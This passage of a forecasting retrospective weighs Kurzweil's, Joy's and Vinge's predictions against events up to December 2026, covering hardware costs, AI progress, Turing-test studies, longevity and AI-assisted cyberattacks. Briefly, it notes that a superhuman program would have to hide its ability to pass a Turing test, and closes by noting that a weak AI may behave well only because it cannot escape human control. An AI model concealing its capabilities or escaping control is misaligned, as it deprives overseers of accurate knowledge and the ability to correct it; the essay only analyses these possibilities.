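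His forecast of a brain's worth of computing for $4,000 in 2019 therefore failed, though the size of the shortfall depends on the hardware chosen. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, used an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and could do 11 trillion calculations a second, and put the shortfall at about a thousandfold. Against Kurzweil's figure of 20 million billion, the shortfall is nearer 1,800-fold. The Apple computer was a poor choice because graphics cards did far more calculations per dollar. Kurzweil's $4,000 had become about $6,000 with inflation, enough for five of the best gaming cards. Together they would have been nearly 300 times too slow, or about 35 times too slow at the lower precision that neural networks can tolerate.

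Joy's prediction about molecular electronics did not come true. He had expected the technology to mature quickly and to "become enormously lucrative within this decade". Early results seemed encouraging, and in 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported transistors made from single molecules. A year later an investigation found that he had fabricated data, and Bell Labs dismissed him. Other researchers have since made real molecular devices, but nobody builds computers out of them.

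Engineers kept improving silicon instead. They stood the working part of the transistor upright as a thin fin, and later replaced the fin with a stack of tiny sheets. They used extreme ultraviolet light to print finer patterns. They also piled memory chips on top of one another, so Kurzweil was partly right to expect computing in three dimensions. A Pentium III of late 1999 had 28 million transistors and the RTX 5090's main chip has 92 billion, which is one doubling about every two years. Some of that increase comes from making the chip seven times as large.

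The rest of the progress came from running thousands of simple processors side by side and, above all, from spending more money. About twenty of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $30,000 each, match Kurzweil's estimate for the brain at the precision AI developers use. Together they cost about $600,000, not the $4,000 he predicted. But in 2024 the company xAI put 100,000 of these chips in one building, equal to 5,000 brains by his estimate. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines because computing would become cheap, but they have come close to his schedule partly because companies were willing to buy computing while it was still expensive.

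This also counts against Joy, who feared small groups because he assumed that nobody would need large facilities. The strongest AI systems come out of some of the largest and most expensive facilities ever built, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. But anyone can download published models and run the smaller ones on a single graphics card.

### Machine intelligence

Vinge predicted in his abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023. That forecast is hard to judge, because people may have had the means by then without knowing it. The latest date he gave for the creation of superhuman intelligence, 2030, was still four years away.

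The best single piece of evidence in his favour is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

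AI has also become useful for long stretches of ordinary work. Agents, which are programs that carry out many steps without supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Vinge, like Good, meant a mind that surpasses people generally, and current systems are uneven. They still make mistakes on tasks that a person able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could usually do without help.

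Robots are further behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from November 2026, describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That was a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 would be a high rate for a factory worker. Packing parts is still far from making them, and even further from the self-copying robots that Joy thought might follow soon after 2030.

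The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Kurzweil's date of 2029, which sounded extravagant in 1999, is now fairly moderate. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which would be an early stage of the process Good and Vinge described. However, a new forecast cannot confirm Kurzweil's, and these forecasters have just moved their own dates by years.

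Kurzweil has hardly changed his predictions. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and expects people to start connecting their brains to computers through tiny robots in the 2030s. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report on itmania.hu. The report gives the gain in intelligence by 2045 as a millionfold, though he has often said a billionfold. That thousandfold difference equals ten of his annual doublings.

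In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done", and described this as people expanding who they are. That description is generous to his theory, which relied on people merging with the machines to avoid being left behind. In 2026 brain implants mostly help small numbers of disabled patients, while the machines are separate products that people talk to, so capable machines have arrived before people have merged with them.

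The order of events has also surprised Joy's readers. In October 2000 Kurzweil summarised Joy's dangers as germs made in college laboratories, then self-copying nanomachines, and finally robots as intelligent as people "if we manage to survive these first two perils". AI has since overtaken nanotechnology, and may well design any self-copying nanomachines that are ever built. Society will therefore probably not get to practise handling simpler dangers first, as that order would have allowed.

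Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 most people would believe machines that claimed to be conscious also remains open. Opinion was far from settled in 2026, as Fortune's panel shows. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expected many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that they are not conscious and must stay that way.

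### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Turing had left many details of the test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out.

Three judges each hold typed conversations with four candidates, three of them people and one a computer. Each conversation lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The judges must not know the human candidates, and nobody has to tell the truth about their own life. Afterwards each judge labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must do two things:

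- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is stricter than it looks, because even a machine exactly as convincing as the people would quite often rank near the bottom by chance. On the other hand, Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he pays for them, and a single pass wins the bet. A session includes at least three trials, but the general rules leave open whether the computer has to pass them all. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third must decide such details.

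The bet was still open in December 2026, but researchers had run several easier tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat on a split screen with a person and a program for five minutes, then pick the person. Their 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. In some games the researchers told the program only that it was taking a Turing test. In others they gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, provided a baseline. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new people. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results.

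| Program | Taken for the human in 5 minutes, with persona | In 5 minutes, without persona | In 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not included |
| GPT-5 | not included | not included | 59%, with persona |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56%, with persona |
| GPT-4o | not included | 21% | not included |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 scored above 50 per cent, the score expected of a program that nobody could distinguish from a person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, took this as a sign that the experiment was flawed. They pointed out that almost a quarter of judges mistook ELIZA for a person, that participants switched between judging and answering, and that nobody earned a bonus for being right.

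Careless judging cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, though. Suppose that every judge who fell for ELIZA was guessing. An equal number of guessers would have chosen correctly by luck, so 46 per cent of the judges were guessing. If the same share guessed when judging GPT-4.5, the attentive judges must have chosen it over the real person about 93 per cent of the time to bring its score to 73 per cent. Guessing could explain much more of LLaMa's 56 per cent, because it moves any program's score towards 50 per cent, which is all a program needs to reach.

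Rahimov and colleagues then ran their own comparison of a simple test and a stricter one. In the simple test, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and said whether it was human. In the stricter test, they had five minutes with a person and a program side by side, passed a short quiz on the instructions, and earned double pay if they identified both correctly. The human partner earned the bonus too, so the two people had a reason to work together. An ordinary language model passed the simple test and failed the strict one.

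Judges also did better without a time limit. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) let each game run until the judge had decided, which typically took more than five minutes. GPT-4 Turbo fooled only one judge in 37 games. But it was older than the models that Jones and Bergen found most convincing, so the result could be due to the extra time, the weaker model, or both. The 15-minute games are more informative about newer models, which still passed, although GPT-5's lead over the human was smaller than GPT-4.5's had been in five-minute games.

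*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test held in Finnish in May 2026. Each judge sent written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and compared the answers, repeating this at least three times. The model passed, though only 36 people completed the experiment. The test is a useful check on whether the English-language results depended on the huge amount of English text available for training.

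None of this settles the bet, because a two-hour test with a judge whom a hostile committee member helped choose is far harder than 15 minutes with a stranger. But it does make Kurzweil the favourite. In response to Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put his chance of winning at 85 per cent.

The test may no longer measure what either man had in mind. Judges mostly made small talk, and they took typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program is, not how intelligent it is. A program with superhuman mathematical ability would have to hide it to pass. The persona results support Bergen's view, since the same model with the same knowledge doubled its score when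 it was given a persona.

### Who marks the forecasts?

In 2010 Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009. He counted 147 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. *Futurist predictions* notes that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has repeated this figure. In an earlier count of 108 forecasts from the same book, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in all.

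Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, asked volunteers to rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that nine people who answered his own appeal rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30 per cent true or weakly true. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record.

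Much of the gap comes from how people read the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. Most readers would not call a phone in a pocket embedded in clothing. He also marked as correct his forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboards, counting cameras and music players as computers. That is more reasonable, since his original sentence was about devices that make calls and give directions, and touchscreen phones soon made the forecast true.

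Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. Because he had organised the book by decade, he counted a forecast as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true. Under stricter marking, a few months could change the result. Nobody sold a translating telephone in June 2009, but several translation applications for phones were on the market by December.

The three totals of 108, 147 and 172 forecasts come from a single book, so the score also depends on how the marker divides the text into forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two forecasts, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half the credit for predicting that local roads would not change. Splitting can also lower his score, because if several forecasts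 depend on one invention that never arrives, a single mistake can count against him several times.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. This time about 24 per cent of the marks were true or weakly true and 65 per cent were false or weakly false. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, nearly all about virtual reality or simulated touch, and marked all five false. They gave the highest marks to the forecasts that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a problem despite strong encryption.

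Some predictions that had failed by 2019 have since come true. Within a year, COVID-19 had moved many lessons and meetings online, as Kurzweil had forecast, though he had not foreseen the cause. His forecast that people would start taking automated personalities as companions and lovers was premature in 2019 but is plainly true now. One commenter on Armstrong's first study noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, and the pattern has grown stronger since. His method should have produced roughly the opposite result, because he based his hardware forecasts on a measured trend and his software forecasts mostly on a hunch.

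No one has graded a comparable list of predictions by another forecaster from 1999, so it's hard to say whether 42 per cent, or even 24 per cent, is a good score. A cautious person could have scored far higher by predicting only what was almost certain to happen.

### Longer lives

Kurzweil's forecasts of benefit have been least accurate about the body. In his chapter on 2019, he predicted that life expectancy would have risen to over 100 years. The world average that year was about 73, and the highest national figures were around 85. American life expectancy rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79 in 2024, an average gain of about five weeks a year.

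In 2010 Kurzweil argued that gains would come faster because medicine had become an information technology. Researchers could now read genes, design treatments on computers and test them in simulations, and he said all three abilities were improving exponentially. He was right about reading genes. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000. But a new drug still has to go through years of trials in people. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers have to wait to see whether the patients' cancer returns, and cheaper sequencing does not shorten that wait.

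The death rate from cancer has fallen, as Kurzweil forecast for 2009. Adjusted for age, the American rate is about a third lower than in 1991. Much of the decline came from people smoking less, along with earlier diagnosis and better treatment, so bioengineering explains only part of it. Cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so it has not been nearly eliminated, a claim Kurzweil gave to Molly, his imaginary reader, and did not make in his own voice.

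Kurzweil now makes a bolder forecast. He expects that in the early 2030s people who look after themselves will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds at least a year to their remaining life for every year they live. Judging by life expectancy at birth, which is a rough guide, progress would have to become more than ten times as fast within a decade. AI may greatly speed up the search for treatments, but it would also have to speed up proving that they work, and nobody can quickly observe whether a treatment lets people live to 120.

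### The harms

Joy was wrong to think self-copying programs could at worst disable machines and networks. Around 2010 a self-copying program called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun. In 2017 another, WannaCry, locked computers in English hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Joy's distinction between software and physical replicators became weaker as more of the physical world came to depend on networks.

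On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to stronger ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

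Joy's idea about access fits these attacks better than his idea about replication does, because the programs need not spread by themselves. People can now copy without limit much of a hacker's skill, which once took years to learn, and this is close to the knowledge-enabled danger he described. But the harm falls far short of mass destruction. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This gives some support to Kurzweil's faith in defences, at least where people use them.

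The fears at the centre of Joy's essay have not come true. Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine, so none has escaped. No individual or small group is known to have released an engineered plague. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but they agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon. Robots have not displaced humanity and cannot reproduce.

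This record is some evidence against the claim that knowledge alone was already enough. If there had been a 10 per cent chance every year since 2000 of somebody releasing an engineered plague that killed millions, the chance of getting through 26 years without one would be only about 6 per cent, so the true risk was probably lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 77 per cent. The record therefore makes the most alarming estimates for those years unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk that would be intolerable over a century. It also covers a period in which making a germ took more skill than it may take in future.

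The record through 2026 provides almost no evidence about whether superhuman machines will be dangerous. The machines did not exist yet, so someone who thinks they will be harmless and someone who thinks they will kill everyone would both have expected people to be alive that December. People's survival therefore doesn't favor either view. Studying existing AI systems is more informative, but a system too weak to escape human control may behave well because of that weakness.
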